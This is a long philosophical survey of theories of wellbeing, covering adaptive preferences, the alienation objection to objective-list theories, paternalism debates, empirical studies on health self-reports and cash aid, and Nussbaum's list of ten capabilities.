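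But education does more than tell people that other customs exist. Ten years at school may also change a girl's values. Calling all of this "information" hides the question Nussbaum asked about the SEWA videos, which was why we treat some lessons as corrections and others as indoctrination. Baber allows that some women might still prefer a code of female subordination after learning about the alternatives.

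She also accepts that some preferences do adapt. During the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm that gave Stockholm syndrome its name, one hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with her captors, and later said that her values had changed. Baber thinks such cases are rare. Their rarity matters a great deal to an aid agency deciding whether to trust what people tell it, but less to a theory of wellbeing, which has to give the right answer about rare cases too. If the hostage's new preference would have survived full information, Baber's theory implies that leaving with the robbers would have been better for her.

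Many ordinary people seem to share Baber's view that accepting bad treatment can be reasonable. Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted to her situation, but tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was. The story's cultural setting made no difference to their answers, but their gender and politics did. Some also blamed the woman. These answers count against the idea that adaptation is obviously irrational, but they do not show that the woman's life was going well, since a free and rational person can still be in a terrible marriage.

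### Is adaptation the problem?

Dorsey, by contrast, calls adaptive preferences a red herring, on the view that the fact that a preference is adaptive has no significance of its own. Two nuns might love convent life equally, though one turned down a place at medical school to enter the convent and the other entered because she had nowhere else to go and came to love it later. If convent life is good for the first nun, it is hard to see why it should be less good for the second merely because she had no alternative. Similarly, being beaten is presumably just as bad for a woman who had plenty of other options as for one who had none.

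This is a good reason not to define bad preferences by their history, though the history can still be useful evidence. If a woman has only ever known one way of life, her contentment with it is weak evidence of what she would choose if she knew others. An aid worker who hears her say that she is happy therefore has reason to ask further questions. But once he knows what she would choose, it is no longer clear why the origin of her preference should matter, unless she would reject the preference on learning where it came from.

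Critics often describe people with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy. The philosopher Serene Khader instead defines these preferences by an objective standard of the good, and counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing. Khader also asks development workers to deliberate with the people concerned.

This excludes the disappointed opera singer, but only because it assumes that some things are part of flourishing and others are not. Deliberation may narrow the disagreement with subjectivists. If a woman abandons her preference after talking it over, many of them will agree it was never a good guide to her wellbeing. If she keeps it, a subjectivist will say her considered view determines what is good for her, whereas someone who judges by flourishing may still think she is badly off.

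Baber expects most people to choose better lives once they can. In *Beyond adaptive preferences*, Knowles criticises the assumption that people naturally move away from subordination and towards flourishing. If some people are drawn to subordination even when they have alternatives, deliberation and new options may not change their preferences.

Many disabled people say that their disability does not make their lives worse, and others dismiss this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes uses such cases to show how easily people can dismiss good testimony by giving it that label. Unless one already believes that disability is bad, a disabled person's contentment is no more suspect than anyone else's. People who became disabled as adults have also lived both with and without a disability, whereas a woman who was never taught to read has no such comparison to draw on. Their experience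 might have lowered their standards, but it might equally have taught them something that non-disabled people don't know.

### What people report about their health

Sen supported his argument with a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, which asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that the widows had quietly accepted their condition. Nussbaum adds that the widowers may have been complaining partly because they had lost the person who looked after them. Sen's comparison also relies on the general condition of widows, not on examinations of the women surveyed.

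Sen later pointed to a similar contrast between Indian states. Kerala had the highest rate of reported illness, although its people were the best educated and lived longest. Bihar, where lives were shorter, had a low rate. Low expectations could explain the difference, but so could the chronic diseases that come with longer lives.

*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) proposed testing Sen's view by comparing social groups. If disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, they should report less of it. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (Jyani, Prinja and colleagues, 2023) says that some Indian surveys found that the rich reported more illness, but that recent evidence suggests the opposite.

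Jyani and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 2,311 adults in five states. Each respondent imagined living for ten years in a described state of health, and said how many years in perfect health would be equally good. Someone who answered seven valued that state at 0.7. The study found effects of age, religion and state of residence on the answers, but not of income or education. People who were ill gave the same condition a lower value than healthy people did, whereas adaptation would predict a higher one. But the interviewers described each condition, so the study could not test whether people notice their own illnesses.

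Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared self-reports with test results for 1,149 Indians aged 45 to 85. The survey they used asked people whether a health professional had ever diagnosed them with high blood pressure or chronic lung disease, then measured their blood pressure and breathing. The self-reports missed so much disease that a researcher who relied on them would underestimate its effects by more than 80%. In an English study of high blood pressure, the equivalent figure was 68%.

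High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and people who rarely see a doctor have no diagnosis to report. These respondents may have wanted good health as much as anyone without knowing that they lacked it. The study gives a strong reason not to use self-reports to decide who needs treatment, but no reason to think that people had stopped caring about their health. Comparing reports with blood pressure readings also can't show that an illness is bad for someone who knows about it and doesn't mind.

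### Becoming disabled and becoming poor

Panel studies interview the same people year after year, so they can show whether satisfaction recovers after someone becomes disabled or poor. The ratings alone don't show why it recovers. One person's rating might rise from four to six on a ten-point scale because they learned new skills and made new friends, another's because they stopped hoping for much, and a third's because they began to use the scale differently. A subjectivist and an objective list theorist could accept the same data and still disagree about how well each person was doing.

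Most of the evidence such a study can provide about poverty comes from people whose circumstances changed and who could compare being poor with something better, so it provides little evidence about a woman who has been poor all her life.

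## Can something be good for a person who does not care about it?

Suppose a deprived woman is content, and would still be content if she were well informed and reasoned carefully. Anyone who thinks she is badly off must believe that some things are good for people who do not care about them. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) gives the best-known statement of the reason. Railton wrote that what is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He called any view that denies this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this the alienation objection and use it mainly against objective theories.

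Imagine two pianists, Marta and Ines, who play equally well and give the same concerts. Marta loves music. Ines knows as much about it as Marta does, has thought about it carefully and believes it is worthless. She plays to pay the rent and feels nothing while playing. Playing is useful to her, but if Railton is right, it does not in itself make her life better.

### How much caring is enough?

Railton's claim covers only what is good for a person, not every value judgement, so stealing can be wrong even if the thief doesn't care. It also allows for ignorance and irrationality. Music might be good for Ines even if she is indifferent to it because she has never heard a piano in tune. Rosati's 1996 version requires that a person be capable of caring about a thing under suitable conditions, since her good must be "made for" or "suited to" her. On Sumner's theory, playing the piano could benefit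 Ines only by contributing to an informed and autonomous satisfaction with her life. Under all three views, playing does not benefit Ines if she is informed, reasons well and could never come to care about music.

Even if practising would be good for Ines, it does not follow that anyone may make her do it. Fletcher (2013) makes this general point in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*.

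Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, finds four different requirements in the philosophical literature on alienation. The first is that a person's good must fit her, the second that it must not alienate her, the third that it must not leave her cold, and the fourth that she must have the authority to decide what it is. Alwood argues that no theory can fully meet the second. Suppose John believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When he gets ordinary things he wanted, he insists that they do nothing for him. A desire theorist must conclude that he is mistaken. If he always makes this mistake, he is alienated from his own good even though it consists in getting what he wants. *The new internalism about prudential value* (2024) also argues that tying a person's good to her positive attitudes does not guarantee that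 she won't be alienated from it.

Subjectivists can reply that John at least wanted the things he got, so he is not completely alienated from them. Alwood finds this reply plausible but thinks it gives subjectivists no special advantage, because hedonists who regard pleasure as a kind of sensation can also hold that nobody is completely alienated from their own pleasure.

Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, tries to identify the kind of alienation that really is intolerable. Dorsey had proposed that a thing is good for a person only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo objects that babies and dogs can't value anything, although their health is surely good for them. The proposal also has an odd implication. Suppose someone spends her life dancing, eating and playing, and enjoys all of it, but does not value enjoyment. If enjoyment is the only good in her life, the proposal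 implies that she is no better off than if she had stared at a wall. Fanciullo proposes instead that a thing is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling about it. Motivation alone is not enough, because Quinn's man with the radios has that.

Ines might not care about music in two ways. She might believe that it is worthless but still feel a thrill when a difficult passage goes well, in which case Fanciullo allows that playing could be good for her. If she feels nothing at all, then on this view playing can't be good for her.

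Fanciullo defends this requirement with the case of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and toxic, and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd on almost any theory to tell Ann that these things are good for her, since an objective list can include loving relationships without including toxic families. Ines is a better test because there is nothing wrong with the music she plays, and people are more likely to disagree about whether it is good for her.

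### What objective lists contain

Most objective lists name several goods. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) gives the examples of loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure.

Critics ask why some things are on the list and others aren't. Fletcher replies that hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good either, and that all explanation stops somewhere. He compares an objective list to the Ten Commandments, which identify wrong acts without explaining what makes them wrong. To test whether something belongs on the list, he suggests imagining two people who have the same goods, then giving it to only one of them. If her life seems to go better than the other's, it probably belongs. He admits this test can mislead, for example when people are thinking about what the thing is useful for.

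Reichlin (2025) does offer an explanation in *The Desirability of the Good*. He argues that the goods on the list are all desirable because each meets five conditions. Most people want it most of the time, and most people who have it welcome it. The satisfaction it brings lasts. People who overlook its benefit can usually learn to appreciate it, and they miss it badly when they lose it, as people do with their health. He thinks people's desire for these goods is evidence that they are good, but doesn't make them good.

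Reichlin thinks this link with desire weakens the alienation objection. The link does show that an objective list can stay close to what people generally care about, but Railton's requirement applies to each person separately. Ines can agree that most people love music and would miss it, and still not care about it herself.

### Rejecting the requirement

Arneson, who had asked Sen how a capability could matter to someone who gave it no weight, later defended an objective list account of wellbeing in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). Ten years earlier, he had defined welfare as the satisfaction of idealised preferences. Xian and Mao (2026), in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, trace the change to three problems. Oppression might damage a person so badly that she would endorse her meagre wants even after ideal deliberation. A person can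 also be wrong about his own good, as Rawls's grass counter seems to be. And people want things that have nothing to do with their own good, such as the relief of a distant famine. A preference theory can't exclude these wants without some prior idea of what welfare is.

As Xian and Mao recount, Arneson rejected Railton's kind of requirement using the example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it has no value because she accepted a silly aesthetic theory without examining it. Arneson argued that such a poor reason can't cancel the good of having written the poem. To answer the objection that the poem is good but doesn't benefit Samantha, he compared two lives that differ only in that one contains excellent poetry. He expected most people to judge the life with the poetry better for the person living it.

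In another version of the case, Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her back, but she is a Stoic who thinks that emotional attachments make life worse, so she neither endorses nor wants the relationship. Arneson found it implausible that her philosophy could make the relationship worthless to her. He suspected that people accept the endorsement requirement because they confuse it with the empirical generalisation that endorsing good things usually helps people get them.

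Arneson concluded that the goods in a person's life "need not be tinged with enjoyment nor colored by desire". But he allowed that satisfaction can be one of the goods on the list, and that a life might need a minimum amount of it to count as good overall. So Marta is better off than Ines, and if the rest of Ines's life is as joyless as her concerts, she does not have a good life. On Arneson's view, though, her playing can still count in her life's favour.

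Neither version of Samantha is quite like Ines. The poet's low opinion of her poem rests on bad reasoning, so Railton could agree that the poem is good for her. The Stoic disapproves of her love but still feels it, so she is not indifferent to the relationship. The two cases show that something can be good for a person who has a low opinion of it, but not that it can be good for someone who would feel nothing for it however clearly she thought.

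We can apply Arneson's comparison to Ines by imagining a twin who is just as bored but stuffs envelopes for the same pay. Many people would find Ines's life more impressive than her twin's, but it is less obvious that her life is better for Ines. Comparing whole lives makes it easy to confuse the two judgements.

As a compromise, Xian and Mao propose that a listed good benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it. Indifference does not stop the good from benefiting her, but a considered judgement that it has no value for her does, so music is not good for Ines. They count a rejection as rational if it is free of misinformation and psychological distortion, even if the person's reasons are incorrect. Yet they dismiss the Stoic's rejection of love because it rests on a mistaken philosophy, although a Stoic who had thought hard about attachment could meet their definition. Rejection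 is also hard to separate from indifference, since someone who thinks that music would do her neither good nor harm has more or less judged that it has no value for her.

### Goods that already involve caring

Fletcher accepts Railton's requirement and chooses a list of goods that meets it: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He argues that nobody can have any of these without some positive attitude. For example, friendship requires affection and achievement requires an aim.

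The theory is still objective. Fletcher describes an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels pleasure anyway, it is good for him, even though he does not want it. A person's attitudes help determine whether he has a certain good, but if he has it, it benefits him whether or not he approves of it.

On this theory, Marta gets both pleasure and achievement from her playing. Ines gets no pleasure, but she may still get achievement. Fletcher thinks that achieving something involves aiming at it, and that aiming is a desire or something like one. Ines aims to play the sonata well and succeeds. If that is enough for achievement, her performance is good for her even though she feels nothing, which is the result Fletcher wanted to avoid. Fanciullo suggests that all of Fletcher's goods arguably involve positive feeling, but this is true of achievement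 only if it takes more than a successful aim. Fletcher could add that a person must care about what she achieves, in which case Ines would gain nothing from her playing.

A list that meets the requirement also has to leave out many familiar goods. Fanciullo says a typical list contains life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, rational activity, religion and happiness. Play, friendship and happiness meet the requirement of positive feeling, and aesthetic experience might. Knowledge doesn't, because a person can know a trivial fact without caring about it. Fletcher doesn't list knowledge separately. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, the real good may be that she has achieved a goal of finding something out or exercised an intellectual virtue.

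Fletcher's list includes neither literacy nor health. Learning to read might help the woman who cannot read, and has no wish to, achieve things or make friends. But if she already has plenty of achievements and friends, an aid agency using this list would have no reason to think illiteracy in itself made her life worse. Fletcher largely avoids the alienation objection, but he does so by leaving out the kinds of goods that most often lead people to accuse a list of imposing values.

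### Caring about something worthwhile

Hybrid theorists keep a wider range of goods but count them only when a person cares about them. Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty have no value for someone who takes no pleasure in them, and that pleasure in many other things has no value either. On this view, a person's good consists of engaging in worthwhile activities that she strongly wants to engage in. Shelly Kagan explored a similar idea in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009), and Joseph Raz connected wellbeing with the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable activities. Richard Kraut argued in 1994 that for a person's life to go well, she must love something, it must be worth caring about, and she must be related to it in the right way. A music lover who never hears music presumably fails the last condition.

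A hybrid theory gives the answer Railton would want about the pianists. It implies that Marta's playing is good for her because music is worthwhile and she loves it, but that Ines's playing isn't good for her, however well she plays, because she doesn't love it.

The grass counter is a harder case. Suppose he has tried music and friendship, knows the alternatives well, and loves counting grass as much as Marta loves Schubert. If counting grass is not worthwhile, Parfit's version implies that his delight in it adds nothing to his wellbeing. He can object that a hybrid theorist dismisses the one thing he cares about by a standard of worth he doesn't share, even though the theorist doesn't credit him with goods he doesn't care about. The theorist is therefore still judging his life by outside values, which was part of the original dilemma.

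A hybrid theorist might reply that counting grass is more worthwhile than it looks, because it takes patience and close attention. But if patience and attention are enough, almost any absorbing pursuit will qualify, and a hybrid theory will differ little from a subjective one. She could instead say that pleasure is good for people whatever its object. The grass counter then benefits from his hobby, but she has given up the claim that a pleasure must have a worthwhile object to be good for someone.

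A more promising change would keep caring as a requirement and let the worth of the object only add to the benefit. Ines would then gain nothing from playing, the grass counter would gain something from counting, and Marta would gain more from music. Every wholehearted life would have some value, but the grass counter would still rank below Marta, although he loves grass as much as she loves music and thinks he is doing just as well. A theorist could instead let either caring or worth be enough for some benefit, but Ines's joyless concerts would then be good for her.

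Hybrid theories also help only partly with people who have learned to want too little. If a woman has devoted herself to obeying her husband, a hybrid theorist can deny that obedience is worth her devotion, and so deny that it makes her life go well. But if she has no interest in learning to read and never would have, a theorist who thinks things are good in themselves for people only if they care about them can't say she is missing such a good by being illiterate.

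## Does an objective account of wellbeing justify overriding choices?

Suppose an objective theory is right, and learning to read would be good for a woman who has no interest in it and never would have. An official who believes this might want to fine her for missing literacy classes. The theory alone doesn't justify the fine.

Someone who wants to fine a woman for skipping literacy classes has to know what is good for her in particular, which is harder than knowing that literacy is good for people in general. The classes might take up hours she now spends with a dying parent, and most objective lists of wellbeing include loving relationships too. The fine also has to lead to her learning to read. She might sit through the lessons and learn nothing, or pay the fine and eat less. Even if reading would be good for her and the fine would get her to learn, she may have a right to decide for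 herself, or deciding for herself may matter more to her life than reading would.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal arguments against paternalism. One is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. The other is that it violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. Someone can accept either argument and still believe that some things are good for people who don't want them.

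### Mill, Raz and Feinberg

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never enough to justify compelling an adult of sound mind. One of his reasons was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, while society has to rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit the case. An objectivist can agree that people are usually the best judges of their own good.

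Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, notes that a utilitarian argument of this kind creates only a presumption against interference. Others may sometimes know better, as when an engineer can judge whether a bridge will hold and a walker can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a possible reply: if nobody can reliably tell helpful interventions from harmful ones, a rule against all of them may be best. That reply seems too pessimistic for cases like the bridge, but less so for decisions about marriage or careers.

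Mill also thought choosing was valuable in itself. He wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Dworkin notes that even this argument permits some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, since a slave loses the freedom to make later choices.

Joseph Raz gave the state a larger role than Mill did. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments should help people live well and may favour worthwhile pursuits over worthless ones, but he opposed using force to do this in most cases. He thought that living well in modern societies includes choosing one's own path from a range of worthwhile options. Someone who takes up a good pursuit because the police will punish her otherwise has not chosen it, so force tends to defeat its own aim.

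This is convincing about religion or friendship, but not about everything on a typical list. A seatbelt saves a driver's life just as well if he wears it only to avoid a fine, and Raz accepted some interference with the means people use, such as safety rules. Literacy is also a difficult case for him. Many people learned to read because adults made them go to school, but reading is no less useful to them and may even have given them more options.

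The official might therefore satisfy both Mill and Raz, but he would still have to answer Joel Feinberg, who argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that competent adults are sovereign over their own lives, much as states are over their territory. A country may not annex its neighbour even if it would govern it better. Feinberg's view does not depend on any theory of wellbeing, so an objectivist can hold it and conclude that the woman has a right to remain illiterate.

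Feinberg accepted soft paternalism. In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and we can't warn him because we don't share a language. We may hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage, but if he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. Feinberg demanded more evidence that a choice was voluntary when its consequences were more dangerous or harder to reverse. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a view about what is bad for people, because someone has to judge how bad the consequences would be.

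### Paternalism in the name of a person's own preferences

Subjectivists can also support interference. If a woman's wellbeing consists in getting what she would want if informed, ignorance or haste can lead her to choose against it, and someone else might choose better.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised a mild version of this idea as "libertarian paternalism". In *Nudge* (2008), they proposed arranging choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put the healthy food at eye level, and an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Under the Save More Tomorrow scheme, employees agree now to save part of their future pay rises, which they find easier than giving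 up money they already receive.

A subjectivist can also justify coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "weak" paternalist, who overrides people's choice of means but not their ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother with his seatbelt, a weak paternalist may make him wear it. She would leave alone a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair to safety. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly similarly defended coercive laws as a way to help people reach goals they already have. Feinberg would permit much less coercion than this, however many objective goods he believed in.

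People's own judgement is often hard to identify. A man may want cake at dinner and regret it in the morning, and neither judgement is obviously more his own. An employee who stays in the pension plan by default may be glad he did, but if the default had been to take the cash, he might have been glad of that instead. Thaler and Sunstein reply that someone has to choose a default, because every arrangement makes some choices more likely than others. This is true, but it doesn't settle which default the staff would endorse. An employer who doesn't know may choose what he would want himself.

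### What is wrong with paternalism?

People seem to object to paternalism for more than the loss of liberty. That loss is a common explanation of what is wrong with paternalism, and it explains why a ban is worse than a warning. But a speed limit takes away as much liberty when it is meant to protect pedestrians as when it is meant to protect drivers from themselves, and many people object only to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves the money to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money and has lost no liberty, but might well resent the arrangement.

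Perhaps paternalism is wrong because it makes people's lives go worse, either because the paternalist makes mistakes or because running one's own life is part of living well. This explains why interfering in someone's marriage is usually worse than interfering with their choice of ladder. It also implies that paternalism isn't wrong when it helps the person overall. Kantians reject that implication because they think forcing or deceiving a competent adult for her own good fails to respect her as a rational agent, however well things turn out.

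Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is wrong because of the paternalist's attitude. Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a paternalist substitutes her own judgement for another person's on a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks hers is better. Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that the core of paternalism is a negative judgement about someone's ability to pursue his own interests, and that acting on this judgement treats an adult as less than a free and equal citizen. Both accounts explain why the child might resent the father's will.

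It is harder to explain why the negative judgement is wrong when it is accurate. If a man always underestimates how long he needs to pack, his wife may tell him that their train leaves half an hour earlier than it does. The lie may be objectionable, but she can think poorly of his timekeeping and still regard him as her equal. People can have equal moral standing without being equally good at making decisions. Quong can reply that the wrong is only presumptive, so a large enough benefit may outweigh it. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that the account still makes impossible demands if we have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world.

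Overriding people's choices is more plausibly an insult when a policy singles out a group. If a town gives food parcels to its poorest families and cash to everyone else who needs help, people may come to see the poor as unable to manage, and the poor may come to see themselves that way. This would harm their standing, even if some of the families would have spent the money badly.

### Subsidies and advice

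Suppose the official drops the fines and instead makes the literacy classes free, pays people a little to attend, and puts up posters recommending them. Critics who object only to the loss of liberty would then have little to complain about except the taxes that pay for this, while those who object to the loss of wellbeing would have to show that the classes waste people's time or the money.

Quong objects to many subsidies. If people already have a fair share of resources, a government that pays for opera tickets instead of letting them keep the money seems to think they would spend it unwisely. But an opera house is expensive, and people who would gladly share the cost may be unable to organise themselves to do so. A government can step in for that reason without thinking badly of anyone's judgement. This defence helps the official less. If he offers the woman lessons because he expects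 her to spend cash on something else, Quong has described his motive correctly, though offering someone a free class may be a fairly small insult.

The posters are harder to condemn on any of these accounts. An official who gives a woman reasons and lets her weigh them treats her as someone who can judge, unless the posters are condescending.

Those who object to recommendations usually object to perfectionism, not paternalism. Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, describes Quong as denying that a liberal state may promote or discourage ways of life because of their intrinsic value. On that view, the posters are wrong if their message is that a life with books is better, but not if they only explain how literacy helps people understand a contract. Begon (2013), in *Policy without Paternalism*, combines the two objections, arguing that Nussbaum's approach is especially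 open to the charge of paternalism because it relies on an independent account of what a flourishing life requires. Begon would define capabilities as opportunities to exercise control over certain areas of life.

### Deferring to people's own values

In 2015 the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued that when a government policy aims at people's wellbeing, it should promote what those people see as good for them instead of trying to apply the correct theory of wellbeing. For a hedonist that would be pleasure, and for a follower of Aristotle it would be excellence. They call this view "pragmatic subjectivism". It rests on respect for persons, and it defers to people's values rather than to every passing preference. An objectivist can accept it, because it restricts what governments may do without claiming that people's values determine what is good for them.

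Some critics doubt that policy can avoid theories of wellbeing in this way. If a government consults people's values because they are evidence of how well people are doing, it needs some idea of wellbeing to recognise when that evidence is misleading. Haybron and Tiberius can reply that the government owes people this deference whether or not they are right about their own good. But then the proposal depends on a view of respect that people may not share if they think respecting a woman includes caring whether she is ill.

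A further problem with the proposal is that if a woman has learned to value her own obedience, a government that promotes what she values will help her obey. The government could still outlaw forced marriage as unjust, without appealing to anyone's wellbeing, so the proposal needn't leave her unprotected. But it would give an adviser no reason based on her own wellbeing to encourage her to want more.

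Haybron and Tiberius's proposal doesn't rule out paternalism either. An official could ban cigarettes by appealing to a smoker's own concern for his health. They would need a separate principle about interference to protect his choice. The proposal is also hard to apply to shared services, because a town can't build separate water supplies for people with different views of wellbeing. Officials would probably concentrate on things that nearly everyone values, such as health and safety, and end up with something like a short list of goods.

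### An experiment on restricting other people's choices

Mill's doubts about whether helpers know best can partly be tested. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people in a laboratory in Cologne to decide which options later participants would have. Each option combined a payment that day with one six months later, and anyone who wanted more money at once had to accept less overall. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 that day plus €9 in six months, or €4 that day plus €2 in six months. The 303 people could remove one or two of the three options, though they gained nothing by doing so. They could instead write a message or mark an option as inadvisable.

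The later participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the available option they had ranked highest. Removing an option therefore couldn't save them effort or spare them temptation, and could only change what they received.

Participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient option 5.1% of the time. About 38% of participants never removed anything. When participants did restrict the other person's options, they said the smaller set was better for that person in 65% of cases and worse in about 26%.

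Economists often justify this kind of restriction by saying that people give too much weight to immediate rewards. To test whether participants were trying to correct this, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments in some rounds by a week, so that no money was available at once. The restrictions did not become looser, so participants seemed to disapprove of impatience in general.

Participants who could remove someone else's options gave some weight to that person's feelings. They let people who called themselves impatient and happy about it take about €0.31 more right away than people who regretted being impatient. But they also relied heavily on their own tastes. Among those who ever removed an option, the most patient let others take about €1 less right away than the least patient did. Participants also expected others to choose as they would themselves. The least patient thought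 that people free to choose would take about €1.30 more right away than the most patient thought.

This led participants to make errors they would have wanted to avoid. Among those who restricted others, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how often their restrictions would change someone's choice, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory task, where lighter drinkers were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

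The experiment is good evidence that a helper's sincere confidence is a poor guide to what someone else wants. It is weaker evidence on whether the helpers chose badly, because nobody measured how the recipients' lives went. Most people would probably do better to wait for €15 than to take €4 now and €2 later, so a patient helper may have been right about them for a poor reason. She would have been wrong about someone who needed €4 for a prescription that afternoon, and she could not tell who that was. The participants were laboratory volunteers deciding for strangers, and an experienced nurse or aid worker may know much more about the people she helps.

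### Cash or a nutrition programme?

Aid agencies must decide whether to give people goods and training or money to spend as they choose. In *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) compared the two approaches in 248 Rwandan villages. The study covered poor households with young children or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman, and households with a malnourished child. In 74 randomly chosen villages, these households could join Gikuriro, a programme that taught nutrition, hygiene and farming, handed out seeds and small livestock, and set up savings groups. In 100 villages, the charity GiveDirectly sent households money by mobile phone and gave them a flyer about child nutrition. The other 74 villages received neither during the study.

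A fair comparison requires both kinds of aid to cost the same, but nobody knew in advance exactly what Gikuriro would cost. McIntosh and Zeitlin therefore varied the size of the cash transfers at random and used the results to estimate the effect of a transfer equal to Gikuriro's actual cost, about $124 per eligible household.

After about a year, neither form of aid at that cost had clearly improved children's growth, dietary variety or anaemia rates. Consumption was about 19% lower with Gikuriro than with the equivalent cash, though neither the programme nor the smaller transfers had clearly changed it compared with villages that got nothing. Cash recipients cut their debts by an estimated 73% and bought more tools, animals and household goods. Gikuriro roughly doubled households' savings.

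The results for debt and savings suggest that families made good use of their freedom. The savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while microfinance lenders charged an average of 22% and informal lenders sometimes charged more than 60%. For a family with both savings and debts, as about a third had at the start, paying off a loan would usually have been a better investment than saving. The programme encouraged people to save, but those who received cash tended to pay off debt instead.

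The evidence against Gikuriro is weaker on nutrition, its main purpose. Households had been in the programme for only eight or nine months when the researchers measured the results, while cash recipients had been getting money for about twelve. A much larger transfer, costing $517 per eligible household, improved diets and, modestly, children's growth, but the study had no nutrition programme at a similar cost to compare it with. McIntosh and Zeitlin mention a programme in neighbouring Burundi that was highly effective and cost at least $676 per household.

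We also can't learn much from the study about overriding choices. Households could decline to take part in Gikuriro, and the programme was largely for small children, who don't decide what the family eats. A government may have good reason to feed a child regardless of what her parents would buy, and that reason isn't paternalistic towards the parents. As for the adults' own lives, an objectivist can read these results as a case for cash. The families who chose for themselves owed less, which matters if security is good for people whether or not they want it.

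## How does Nussbaum defend a single list of capabilities?

The people who write a constitution have to decide what no citizen should go without, and Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten capabilities. They can't leave everything to individual choice, as an aid agency can when it hands out cash and lets each family decide how to use it.

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum argues that governments need a definite list because the general idea of capability gives them too little guidance. Equality seems important for the capability to vote, but she thinks it would be ludicrous for a society to worry about whether everyone had even a minimum capability to play basketball. So nobody can say how equal people's capabilities should be without first saying which capabilities matter.

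### The ten capabilities and the threshold

Nussbaum has changed the wording of the list only slightly since *Women and Human Development*. Every citizen should have a real opportunity for each of the following:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault and domestic violence, and having opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice about reproduction.
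4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind with the help of an adequate education, which includes literacy and basic mathematics and science, and with freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude and justified anger, without fear and anxiety stunting one's emotional development.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and thinking critically about how to plan one's life.
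7. Affiliation: living with other people and caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect, including protection from discrimination.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and seeking work on equal terms with others.

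According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special place because they are involved in all the other capabilities. A prisoner, for example, may have plenty to eat but no say in what she eats or whom she eats with.

Nussbaum (2008) holds in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements* that every citizen is entitled to a threshold level of all ten capabilities. Anyone who falls below the threshold on even one suffers an injustice, however rich the country is. The ten are separate entitlements, so a government can't make up for denying people the vote by building better hospitals. Arneson took this to mean that a society must prioritize bringing everyone up to a good enough level over all its other concerns.

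Nussbaum sets no figures for the threshold and leaves each society to work out the details. What a state can guarantee also depends on how one describes the capability. A state can't make everyone equally able to be healthy, because health depends partly on luck, but it might give everyone equal access to what she calls the social bases of health, such as clinics and clean water.

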